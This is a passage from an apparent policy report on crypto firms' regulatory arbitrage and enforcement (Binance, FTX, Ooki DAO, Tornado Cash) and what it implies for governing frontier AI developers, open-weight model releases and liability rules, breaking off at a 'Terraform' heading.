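Binance neither admitted nor denied most of what the CFTC and FinCEN found. Its guilty plea of 21 November 2023 is firmer evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution* summarises the admissions. Binance announced in 2019 that it would block Americans and opened a separate US exchange, Binance.US, but kept many American customers on its main platform. Zhao and other executives planned to help American VIPs open new accounts in the names of offshore companies. Employees called some VIPs and encouraged them to supply information suggesting they were outside the US. Between August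 2017 and October 2022, US customers brought Binance more than $1.6 billion in profit.

The company also admitted that it had never reported a suspicious transaction to FinCEN, and that its system had matched American customers with users in Iran in trades worth more than $898 million. It agreed to pay $4,316,126,163, made up of a $2.5 billion forfeiture and a $1.8 billion fine, part of which counted towards its settlements with other agencies. FinCEN also required it to leave the United States completely and accept an outside monitor for five years. Zhao, who had told employees that it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission", pleaded guilty to a related charge and resigned as chief executive. President Trump pardoned him and the BitMEX founders in 2025.

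### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX had a more respectable version of the same structure. The main exchange, FTX.com, moved from Hong Kong to the Bahamas in 2021, registered with the regulator there and officially excluded Americans. A separate, much smaller company, FTX US, offered American customers a narrower range of products. It was registered with FinCEN and held money transmitter licences from many states, and in 2021 it bought the CFTC-supervised exchange LedgerX.

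When Bankman-Fried lobbied Congress for new crypto rules, he could point to these American businesses as proof that he welcomed regulation, but most of the customers' money was in the Bahamas. After the collapse, FTX's new chief executive, John Ray, sorted more than a hundred companies into four groups: the US businesses, the main exchange, the venture investments and Alameda Research, a trading firm that had been borrowing customers' deposits. Bankman-Fried had controlled all four. The bankruptcy froze the accounts of the US company's customers too, even though it was a separate company, and its US licences did not let anyone in Washington see what Alameda was doing.

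### What the United States could hold on to

US law first reached these companies through their American customers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act, a foreign business that transmits money has to register with FinCEN if it operates "wholly or in substantial part within the United States". Binance met that definition because it had a million or more American customers, regardless of where its holding companies were.

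The dollar also tied offshore exchanges to the United States. Exchanges can move crypto without a bank, but most eventually want dollars. BitMEX lied to a bank about one of its subsidiaries to move millions of dollars through the US financial system, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Global Cryptocurrency Exchange BitMEX Pleads Guilty To Bank Secrecy Act Offense*. Binance relied on an American partner to issue its dollar stablecoin, which had more than $23 billion in circulation in late 2022. Binance also employed over 100 people in the United States, including several senior executives.

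Extradition helped, but it had limits. Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried in December 2022 at the request of the United States, and he was in New York nine days later. But a country that hands over a suspect can restrict the charges, and prosecutors had to drop one about political donations because the Bahamas had not agreed to it. Zhao flew to Seattle to plead guilty even though he was living in the United Arab Emirates, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. He presumably preferred a few months in prison to running the world's largest exchange as a fugitive.

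All of these forms of pressure worked because the companies and their founders wanted something from the United States. Werbach recalls President Clinton joking in 2000 that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to nail Jello to the wall. China succeeded shortly afterward. Governments could also reach offshore exchanges, but slowly. BitMEX had been trading for almost six years before prosecutors charged anyone.

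### *Morrison* and the limits of securities law

The SEC had a harder time abroad than the agencies that enforced banking and sanctions law. The main obstacle was *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). The bank had bought a Florida mortgage company and later wrote down its value by more than $2 billion. Australians who had bought the bank's shares in Australia sued in New York, arguing that the deception had taken place in Florida.

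The Supreme Court ruled against them. It presumes that Congress legislates only for the United States unless a statute clearly says otherwise, and the main law against securities fraud doesn't. The Court therefore limited that law to securities listed on American exchanges and other securities bought or sold in the United States. The test depends on where the transaction happens, even if someone planned the fraud in Florida.

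Congress responded within weeks by letting federal courts hear fraud cases brought by the SEC and the Justice Department when significant conduct took place in the United States or the fraud had a foreseeable and substantial effect there. In 2019, an appeals court accepted that this extended the SEC's power to foreign transactions. Forkast notes that the Supreme Court has not tested that reading, and warns token issuers that even a small share of sales to Americans would attract the SEC's attention. The new provision covers only fraud, while many of the SEC's claims against crypto exchanges alleged a failure to register.

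A trade on an exchange with no headquarters has no obvious location. In *Williams v. Binance* (2024), American customers sued Binance over tokens that had lost most of their value, and Binance argued that US securities law did not apply. A federal appeals court let the case continue. The customers had placed their orders from the United States, and they alleged that Binance matched the trades on Amazon's servers there. Binance also denied that any other country's securities law covered its exchange, which made it hard to argue that the trades took place in another country.

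### Did enforcement drive crypto abroad?

Crypto companies often warned that American lawsuits would send the industry overseas. Keats, who worked for a crypto company, wrote in *The SEC has spoken* that the suits against Binance and Coinbase "couldn't have come at a better time for Hong Kong and Singapore". Keats pointed out that Circle, an American stablecoin issuer, had received a licence in Singapore that same week. But Circle stayed in the United States and listed its shares in New York two years later. Coinbase also kept its American exchange when it opened one in Bermuda in 2023. Companies that add a foreign office are hedging, which observers can easily mistake for leaving.

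The best evidence for relocation comes from new token offerings. Sharma, Bhatt and Giri (2026), in *Regulatory Migration to Europe*, counted them by region from 2014 to 2021. Before the SEC published its DAO Report in July 2017, Europe had hosted 109 offerings and the rest of the world 145. Afterwards the totals were 1,008 and 1,014. Allowing for the worldwide boom, they estimate that Europe gained about 14 more offerings a month than other regions.

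That large shift may not have been away from the United States. When Sharma and colleagues ran the same test on North America, they found that its offerings had grown about as fast as those elsewhere, whereas an exodus should have caused a relative fall. More than half of Europe's gain disappears without Switzerland, Britain, Estonia, Malta, Cyprus and Gibraltar, several of which were courting crypto businesses at the time. The data also mostly record where a project had registered its company, so some founders may have moved only their paperwork. Sharma and colleagues disclaim any strong causal conclusion.

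Feinstein and Werbach (2021), in *The Impact of Cryptocurrency Regulation on Trading Markets*, tested whether bitcoin and ether trading changed unusually after dozens of regulatory actions in six jurisdictions. For virtually every action, they found no effect on exchanges in the country concerned, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Dog that Didn’t Bark* (2020). They concluded that capital flight should not be a primary concern for regulators. However, the margins of error were wide, and bitcoin and ether were the tokens least at risk from SEC action. The study also predates the suits against Binance and Coinbase.

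*Cryptocurrency Market Reactions to Regulatory News*, by Auer and Claessens, seems to contradict this. It found that prices, trading volumes and user numbers all reacted substantially to news about regulation, and fell most after news of bans or of tokens coming under securities law. Both findings could be right, since a token can lose value worldwide without its traders moving elsewhere.

Chinese exchanges handled more than half of all bitcoin trades by the end of 2013. China banned token sales and exchange trading in 2017 and closed the remaining loopholes in early 2018, which forced the exchanges to relocate, according to *The Looming Threat of China* (2018).

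Rules made in advance can also push trading elsewhere. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) requires crypto firms to obtain authorisation before they operate. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, did not seek authorisation, so several exchanges stopped offering USDT to Europeans by the end of March 2025. In *Does Regulation Bite at Gateways?*, Borri and Shakhnov (2026) compared four exchanges with many European visitors to ten with a more global audience. USDT trading on the first group fell by about 20 per cent relative to the second, but the worldwide split between USDT and its main authorised rival barely changed. The study covers only 15 days on either side of the change, so it cannot show what happened later.

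On this evidence, American enforcement probably influenced where some new projects registered, but nobody has shown that it drove away established companies or much trading. The largest offshore exchanges did not go offshore to escape it either, since BitMEX opened in 2014 and Binance launched eleven days before the DAO Report.

### What a frontier developer can move

BitMEX handled trillions of dollars in trades, apparently with about 130 employees and some rented servers. Training a frontier model takes far more hardware. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, describe the largest system they knew of in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis. It had 200,000 AI chips, which cost about $7 billion, and drew as much power as 250,000 homes. A developer can't quickly move a site that large to an offshore jurisdiction such as the Seychelles, or hide it from satellites.

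The same paper estimates that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in its sample and China 15 per cent. The figures are rough because the sample covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total, and companies have built a great deal of computing capacity since. The leading developers are also concentrated in a few places. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in the San Francisco Bay Area, although Google does much of its AI research in London. Most of their strongest foreign rivals are in Beijing and Hangzhou.

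The supply of chips is even narrower. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest features. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States can restrict many chips made abroad with American technology. Chips therefore give it roughly the same leverage over offshore AI developers that dollar banking gave it over offshore crypto companies. That leverage may be stronger, because an exchange could run for years on crypto alone, while a frontier developer continually needs new chips. *Morrison* is no obstacle, because Congress wrote export control law to cover goods abroad.

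But people do evade chip controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024. Developers can also take their data to chips in other countries. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers with Nvidia chips.

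Regulators lose their advantage once training is over. Customers in almost any country can use a model over the internet, and the weights of even a very large model fit on a few ordinary hard drives. Anyone who copies the weights still needs chips to run the model, but far fewer than it took to train it.

Like crypto exchanges that sincerely try to block users by location, American AI developers have trouble keeping foreign users out. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but the three Chinese developers it accused of distillation in February 2026 allegedly gained access through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Unlike Binance, which wanted its block to fail, Anthropic was trying to keep these users out. A government that relies on location checks should expect some users to get past them even when a company tries hard to enforce them.

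### Arbitrage in AI so far

Some developers have kept products out of the European Union. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU its next models that could process images, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its dispute with European authorities at the time was mainly over privacy law. The licence for its Llama 4 models in 2025 still denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but said within days that it had no plans to leave. Earlier that spring, ChatGPT had gone offline in Italy for about a month after the country's privacy regulator acted against OpenAI. It came back after the company made changes.

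Developers are also building in the Gulf. In May 2025 OpenAI and several partners announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi, where energy and capital are plentiful. A developer that moved to the Gulf to avoid American rules would still need American export licences for its chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for each of two state-backed companies, one in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. The American government has less leverage over chips that have already arrived, because it cannot easily take them back.

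Within the United States, companies can choose which state to operate in. When xAI needed power for its second data centre in Memphis, it installed gas turbines just over the state line in Mississippi, whose regulator let them run temporarily without the usual air permits. Moving can avoid a state's rules about land, air and power, but it works less well for rules about models, because a state can apply those to any developer that serves its residents. A company that moved its headquarters from California to Texas could still be subject to California's rules on models if it kept serving customers there.

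Customers can switch suppliers too. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service because it was good, fast and cheap. He was not trying to avoid any rule, but if American rules made American models much more expensive or less reliable, more companies would have a reason to do the same. They could run an open-weight Chinese model on their own machines without dealing with a Chinese company.

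### China's draft export controls

Until recently, debate over AI exports mostly concerned US restrictions. On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would go through a simpler licensing process. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

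The US Commerce Department took nearly the opposite position in its June order against Anthropic, which covered online use. China's draft is a public proposal for a whole industry, and it would settle in advance whether such use counts as an export. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies already have to register exports of the draft's listed technologies in advance, until the final list takes effect.

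Chinese founders had earlier reasons to doubt that moving abroad would free them from Beijing's control. Manus, an AI agent start-up, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed at the end of that year to sell itself to Meta. Within days, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with export control law.

China and the United States can now both claim authority over the same developer's work. A Chinese company that wanted to run a restricted model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia might need China's permission to use the model there, and the United States could limit its supply of chips. Crypto founders looked for a country where no government would claim authority over them, but a frontier developer that moves abroad may have to satisfy a second government as well as its own.

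### Would strict rules drive developers abroad?

The argument that companies will move abroad is stronger for new projects than for existing ones. The shift that Sharma and colleagues found was in new token sales, which founders could register anywhere. An AI company choosing a site for its next data centre has a similar freedom, and a slow or unpredictable approval process at home could lead it to build abroad. Over ten years, many such decisions could move an industry without any company announcing that it had left. Researchers and investors can also move much more easily than data centres.

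The current leading AI companies would find it hard to move offshore because they need American chips, and most of their computing power, staff and investors are in the United States. They also want to sell in every large market, and moving the head office would not free them from rules that apply to anyone who serves a market. Meta and OpenAI threatened to keep products from Europeans. Losing those products would hurt Europeans, but neither company could avoid European rules and keep its European customers.

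A developer's threat to leave is therefore more credible against some governments than others. The federal government has the strongest position because it controls both the supply of chips and access to the largest market. The EU and California have large markets but no comparable control over chips, so developers can respond by offering less there. Developers would probably not serve a small country that acted alone.

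Controlling chips also gives regulators more influence over frontier models than over less advanced ones. Each year developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability, and Chinese companies are making more of their own chips. A model that needs one of the world's largest data centres today may need only a modest one in a few years, in a country whose government has no interest in American rules.

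## Software with no operator to sue

Binance had no headquarters, but it had founders, staff and bank accounts. Some crypto services have none of these. They consist of smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that run automatically when someone sends an instruction and pays a fee. Once the developers give up the power to change such a program, nobody can switch it off.

Enforcement needs a defendant, a person or company that can be served with legal papers and can obey a binding order to pay a penalty or stop doing something. In August and September 2022, two American agencies acted against services that seemed to have no such defendant.

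### Ooki DAO

A company called bZeroX launched software on the Ethereum blockchain that let people trade tokens with borrowed money. In 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group whose members make decisions by voting with tokens. The group, later renamed Ooki DAO, had no office or directors.

On 22 September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO for running an illegal trading platform. The agency sent the complaint through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted it in the online forum. On 3 October, Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California (2022) accepted this as proper service.

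Four outside groups, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, then filed briefs against the decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023). They argued that the CFTC was really targeting anyone who had ever used the platform. At the hearing, Orrick answered that the agency was suing "an entity, not a technology", according to The Block's *CFTC and crypto lawyers duke it out over service* (2022). He treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a legal category that also covers many clubs. Baker McKenzie's *Service of Process on a DAO* (2022) reports that he also made the CFTC serve two token holders after it emerged that the agency knew who they were.

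No member came to court. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who defended the DAO would have identified themselves as a member and perhaps become liable for its debts. On 8 June 2023, Judge Orrick entered a default judgment with a penalty of $643,542. He held that a DAO is a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and permanently banned the Ooki DAO from trading. He also ordered any company that hosted the DAO's website or supplied its domain name to help take the site down (CFTC, 2023).

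The agency called this a precedent, but it is a weak one because, as with the default judgment in *Wahi*, nobody had contested the facts. The CFTC had also counted voting token holders as members, and Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, calling this regulation by enforcement. Oddly, under this theory even a holder who votes to obey the law becomes a member and shares the liability, while one who never votes may escape it.

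Defendants with more to lose do appear in court. In November 2024, another judge on the same court let an investor sue Lido DAO, a much larger group, as a general partnership. Each partner in a general partnership can be liable for the whole debt, and the alleged partners included Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz.

### Tornado Cash

Ethereum transactions are public, so anyone who learns who owns an address can trace that owner's payments. Tornado Cash is a mixer, which hides the link between the sending and receiving addresses. A user deposits, say, 100 ether into a shared pool, receives a password, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. The more people use the pool, the harder it is to match deposits with withdrawals.

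The developers could at first change the pool contracts, but in 2020 they permanently gave up this power through a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. Some users had good reasons for wanting privacy. One donated to Ukraine's war effort and feared that Russian hackers would trace the gift. But North Korea's Lazarus Group also used the mixer to launder stolen crypto.

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) put the Tornado Cash website and 37 of its smart contracts on the sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with them. Six users sued, lost before the trial judge, and won on appeal in the Fifth Circuit on 26 November 2024 (*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*).

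The 1977 sanctions law lets the president block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The court read the word in its ordinary sense, as something a person can own. An owner has some control over a thing and can stop others from using it, but nobody could alter the pool contracts or stop anyone from using them. OFAC pointed to its own regulations, which define property to include contracts and services "of any nature whatsoever". The judges replied that everything on that list is also something people can own. They noted that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money, and left it to Congress to update the law.

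The Fifth Circuit distinguished these contracts from mutable ones, which someone still manages and could disconnect. A developer who keeps the ability to intervene leaves the software open to sanctions. This creates an awkward incentive to destroy that ability, because doing so may protect the software.

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025 but kept its separate sanctions on Roman Semenov, one of the developers.

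### Prosecuting the developers

Dutch police had arrested another developer, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the original sanctions, and in 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. American prosecutors charged Semenov and Roman Storm, who lived in the United States, in August 2023.

Storm argued that he never held customers' money and could not stop anyone from using the pools. Prosecutors focused on what he could still control, including the website that he and his partners ran and that most customers used to reach the pools. They stood to profit as the service grew, and they knew that criminals were using it. On 6 August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the graver charges of conspiring to launder money and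 to violate sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on those. Storm asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to overturn the conviction.

Two years before the trial, Failla had dismissed a lawsuit by people who had bought fraudulent tokens through Uniswap, a program for swapping tokens. They had sued its developers, and she compared their claim to suing the maker of a self-driving car because somebody used the car to rob a bank. The two outcomes can be reconciled because Uniswap's developers had written a general tool that strangers abused, whereas the jury found that Storm had agreed to help move money he knew came from crime.

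The line between writing software and running a business with it is still unclear. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, a senior Justice Department official, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that the department would not bring new charges like Storm's where software was truly decentralised and nobody else held the user's assets, but his speech does not bind future prosecutors. Older mixers don't raise this difficulty. Bitcoin Fog had an operator who handled the coins himself, so the dispute was over who he was. The D.C. Circuit upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction after finding that the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

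### Where decentralised systems can be controlled

In both cases the authorities had more success against people and companies than against code, which fits Werbach's view that most of these systems keep some central control. His article identifies three points of control for regulators: stablecoins, the application interfaces through which people use a program, and token issuers.

The Tornado Cash sanctions showed how quickly such companies respond. Circle froze the USDC stablecoins held at the listed addresses. GitHub removed the developers' code and suspended their accounts, although OFAC later explained that Americans could still copy and discuss the code. Exchanges can also refuse deposits from a mixer, which matters because a thief eventually wants to spend the money.

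Werbach also draws on the history of file sharing. Napster kept a central index of its users' music, and courts forced it to close in 2001. Its successor Grokster had no such index, but in 2005 the Supreme Court held that a company that promotes its software as a tool for piracy can be liable for what users do with it. Copying continued through programs with no company behind them.

Pressure on intermediaries works better against harms that depend on large numbers of ordinary users, such as unlicensed trading, than against harms that a small group can do alone. Most people will not learn to send instructions directly to a smart contract, so closing a website removes most of the customers. A few skilled and determined users will learn, and in Tornado Cash's case they included the North Korean hackers whom the sanctions were meant to stop.

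### Publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Unlike a smart contract, an open-weight model always has an operator, which helps regulators. The Tornado Cash pools run on a public network whether or not anyone is in charge, but model weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto a computer. That operator may still be hard to find, because copies of the weights are private, while every deposit into a mixer like Tornado Cash is public.

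Developers cannot take a model's weights back once copies have spread. Meta intended to share the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but they leaked in March 2023, within about a week of the model's announcement. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies continued to circulate.

The most capable open-weight model in early December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Moonshot offered it through its own apps on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Between those dates, the company could still have withdrawn the model or changed it for everyone. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that a developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update the safeguards once the weights are public.

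Moonshot therefore made its main safety decision before release. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks, and said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released model solved 81 per cent of tasks, and a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5 per cent. The released model's predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3 per cent, and an open rival from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

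Removing material from the training data is probably harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because stripping out the refusals does not restore knowledge the model never learned. But the cuts prevented only about a sixth of the improvement in hacking ability over Kimi K3. Most of that ability seems to have come with general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Anyone with the weights, enough chips and suitable data can also try to train the missing knowledge back in.

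Moonshot has not mentioned any rule that required it to do this. A week earlier, China had proposed its export controls, and AsiaOne reports that the draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. The company may have had the draft in mind, though it gave a different reason.

### Who is still within reach

The developer of an open-weight model is usually a known company, unlike the members of Ooki DAO. A government can fine it or attach conditions to its next release. Companies also run the sites that distribute weights, and ordering them to remove a model would at least make it harder to find.

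Cloud providers are probably the most useful of these points of control. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly three trillion parameters, so running it takes a group of specialised chips that few individuals own, and most users will rent them or pay a hosting company. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, report that one such company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers at the end of March. A host can ask customers to identify themselves and cut off one who is attacking a hospital's network. Hosts play roughly the role that exchanges play in crypto, and like exchanges they can be bypassed. A capable attacker can use stolen accounts or buy the hardware, and smaller open models don't need a host.

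Washington also cannot order a company in Beijing to delay a release, although it can apply pressure in other ways. Constantin notes that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. American rules on publishing weights would first bind American developers, who do not have the strongest open models.

### Is control before publication the only kind that works?

If no order can recall the weights, and the people most likely to cause a disaster are those best able to avoid hosts and websites, then the last reliable moment to prevent misuse is before the developer uploads the file. American export law is another reason to act early, since it generally does not cover software that is already public. An is-informed letter sent the day after publication could restrict little.

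One reply is that open models trail the best closed ones, so each new ability first appears in a model that a company can still withdraw. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay between the release of the first public closed model with an equal or better score and the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Laboratories may have had private models with those scores earlier, which would make the real gap longer. The gap also depends on the choice of test. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) reports that Kimi scored above every closed model but one on another index from the same firm.

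A delay of a few months is useful if people use it, for example to repair the flaws that a new model can find. But such a short delay limits what restrictions on closed models can achieve. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro has a higher overall score than Claude Fable 5, the model that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep from foreigners in June. Anyone could download Kimi's weights less than five months after Fable 5 came out. The scores measure general ability and not hacking in particular, so the two models may differ in the skill that worried officials. Even so, an order against one closed model seems to delay access to similar abilities by months at most, unless something also governs open releases.

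Defenders of open models also point out that organisations can run them on their own machines without sending private data to a supplier, and that researchers can study them directly. Moonshot argues that they help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This is a fair point, but finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit, so Moonshot's cuts presumably reduced the benefit along with the danger. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency reviewed the evidence on models far weaker than today's, found too little to justify restricting open weights, and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

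The remaining reply is that the Constitution protects code as speech. In the 1990s the US government treated encryption software as a munition and required a licence to publish it abroad. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his source code was protected speech and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. The court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the case was decided. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. The Tornado Cash users also made a free speech claim, but they lost it in the Western District of Texas in *Van Loon v. Dept. of Treasury* (2023) and did not appeal on that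 ground.

Model weights look harder to defend as speech than source code, because programmers write code partly for other people to read, and nobody can read billions of weights in the ordinary sense. But many researchers share their results by publishing weights, and American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication, so a general ban on open weights would be vulnerable to challenge in court. A duty to test the most capable models before release would have a better chance of surviving if it came with published criteria, a short deadline for the government's answer and quick access to a judge.

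## Whether penalties after the harm can prevent it

A court can make a company pay for a disaster, but that threat helps prevent the disaster only if the company takes it seriously beforehand. The economist Steven Shavell worked out when that is likely in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984). The article compares safety rules set in advance with liability, the law that makes people pay for harm they have caused.

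### Shavell's four conditions

The better choice depends on four things:

- Who knows more about the risk. If companies understand it better than the government does, liability lets them choose their own precautions.
- Whether the company can pay. A company with $1 million cannot lose more than that, however much damage it does.
- Whether the company may escape suit. Victims may not know who harmed them, or may each have lost too little to go to court.
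- What each system costs to run. Courts only have work to do after an accident, while inspectors have to check everyone.

Shavell thought governments had broadly made sensible choices. They leave most everyday accidents to lawsuits but directly regulate serious dangers to health and the environment. Pollution, for example, can hurt thousands of people who never learn where it came from.

A companion paper turns the argument into a formula. According to Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company facing only liability picks the level of care that minimises

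cost of care + (chance of an accident × chance of being sued × the smaller of the harm and the company's assets).

Ideally for society, a company would minimise the cost of care plus the chance of an accident times the whole harm. The company itself counts only the damages it expects to pay, which equal the whole harm only if victims always sue and the company can always pay. Otherwise it takes too little care.

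Regulation has a different weakness in this model. The regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Safe companies then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little.

### A precaution that costs $1 billion

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose an AI developer is about to release a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion of harm. A $1 billion precaution would cut that chance to 0.1 per cent.

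The precaution cuts the expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) from $5 billion to $0.5 billion. It saves society $4.5 billion and costs $1 billion, so the developer should take it.

If the developer can pay at most $50 billion, though, the precaution reduces its own expected bill only from $0.5 billion to $0.05 billion. It would spend $1 billion to save $0.45 billion, so it skips the precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer stood to lose at least about $111 billion.

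The chance of escaping suit raises that figure. If victims succeed only half the time, the developer needs about $222 billion at stake.

| Most the developer can lose | Chance it has to pay | Expected liability the precaution saves | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 100% | $0.45 billion | No |
| $200 billion | 100% | $1.8 billion | Yes |
| $200 billion | 50% | $0.9 billion | No |
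| $500 billion | 100% | $4.5 billion | Yes |
| $500 billion | 20% | $0.9 billion | No |

Even a developer that could pay the full damages skips the precaution if it expects to get away with the harm four times out of five. Courts can correct for this by raising damages. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) shows that if an injurer pays only half the time, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. But raising damages has no effect on a company that could not have paid the original sum.

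The example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the more common negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Taking the precaution would then eliminate the developer's expected liability, so it would need $100 billion at stake, instead of $111 billion, for the precaution to be worthwhile. This small improvement depends on a court knowing what precautions the developer should have taken.

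### FTX

By the time FTX failed, Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda, had taken so much of FTX customers' money that John Ray, FTX's new chief executive, found only 105 bitcoins on the main exchange, which owed customers nearly 100,000. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors in FTX and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

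Kaplan also ordered Bankman-Fried to forfeit $11.02 billion, an amount he clearly did not have. An appeals court upheld the order, and in September 2026 he asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026).

Under Shavell's conditions, penalties alone were poorly suited to controlling FTX. Its executives knew about the missing money, while customers and regulators did not. The company could not cover the loss when it failed, and its managers could hope that rising prices would fill the gap before anyone noticed. The threat of prison is supposed to help in this situation because it can deter people who have no money left to lose, but the long sentences for fraud did not deter Bankman-Fried.

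Sam Bankman-Fried may have been unusually hard to deter. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that he had said he would take a coin toss that would destroy the world if he lost, as long as it made the world more than twice as good if he won. One failure is also weak evidence of how often the threat of prison works, since there is no court case when executives stay honest because they fear it.

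FTX's customers recovered much more than people expected in 2022. FTX (2026) announced a fifth round of payments, worth about $900 million, for 31 July 2026. According to Unchained's *FTX to Send Roughly $900 Million to Creditors in Fifth Distribution*, this round brought customers of both the main and the American exchange to 105 per cent of their allowed claims.

Those percentages refer to the dollar value of each account on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Basis Desk's *Crypto Bankruptcies* (2026) explains that US bankruptcy law fixes claims at that day's prices. Bitcoin was then worth just under $17,000, close to its lowest price in two years. At 105 per cent, a customer with one bitcoin was due about $17,700. On 27 November 2026 a bitcoin cost nearly $60,000, so that payment would have bought less than a third of one.

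Customers objected that the coins belonged to them and that they should get them back, or at least receive their current value. The bankruptcy judge, John Dorsey, ruled in early 2024 that the law required him to use 2022 prices. The rule is partly defensible because FTX did not have the coins, and paying bitcoin holders at later prices would have left less for customers who had held dollars. But the 2022 price understates the harm, and it is misleading to call what customers received "full repayment".

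Luck also accounted for much of the money. Crypto prices recovered, and FTX had put $500 million into Anthropic in 2021, a stake that the bankruptcy managers sold for about $1.3 billion. Kaplan refused to count the expected repayments in Bankman-Fried's favour, comparing him to a thief who takes the loot to Las Vegas, wins, and then asks for a shorter sentence because he can pay it back.

Lawyers and other advisers charged close to $1 billion for the clean-up, and most customers with large accounts waited until 2025 for their first payment. The work is still going on. Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed* reports that a judge has let the managers continue trying to recover $1.76 billion that FTX paid to Binance. One large accident can use up years of the savings from relying on courts, which, as Shavell points out, cost nothing until there is an accident.

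### Terraform

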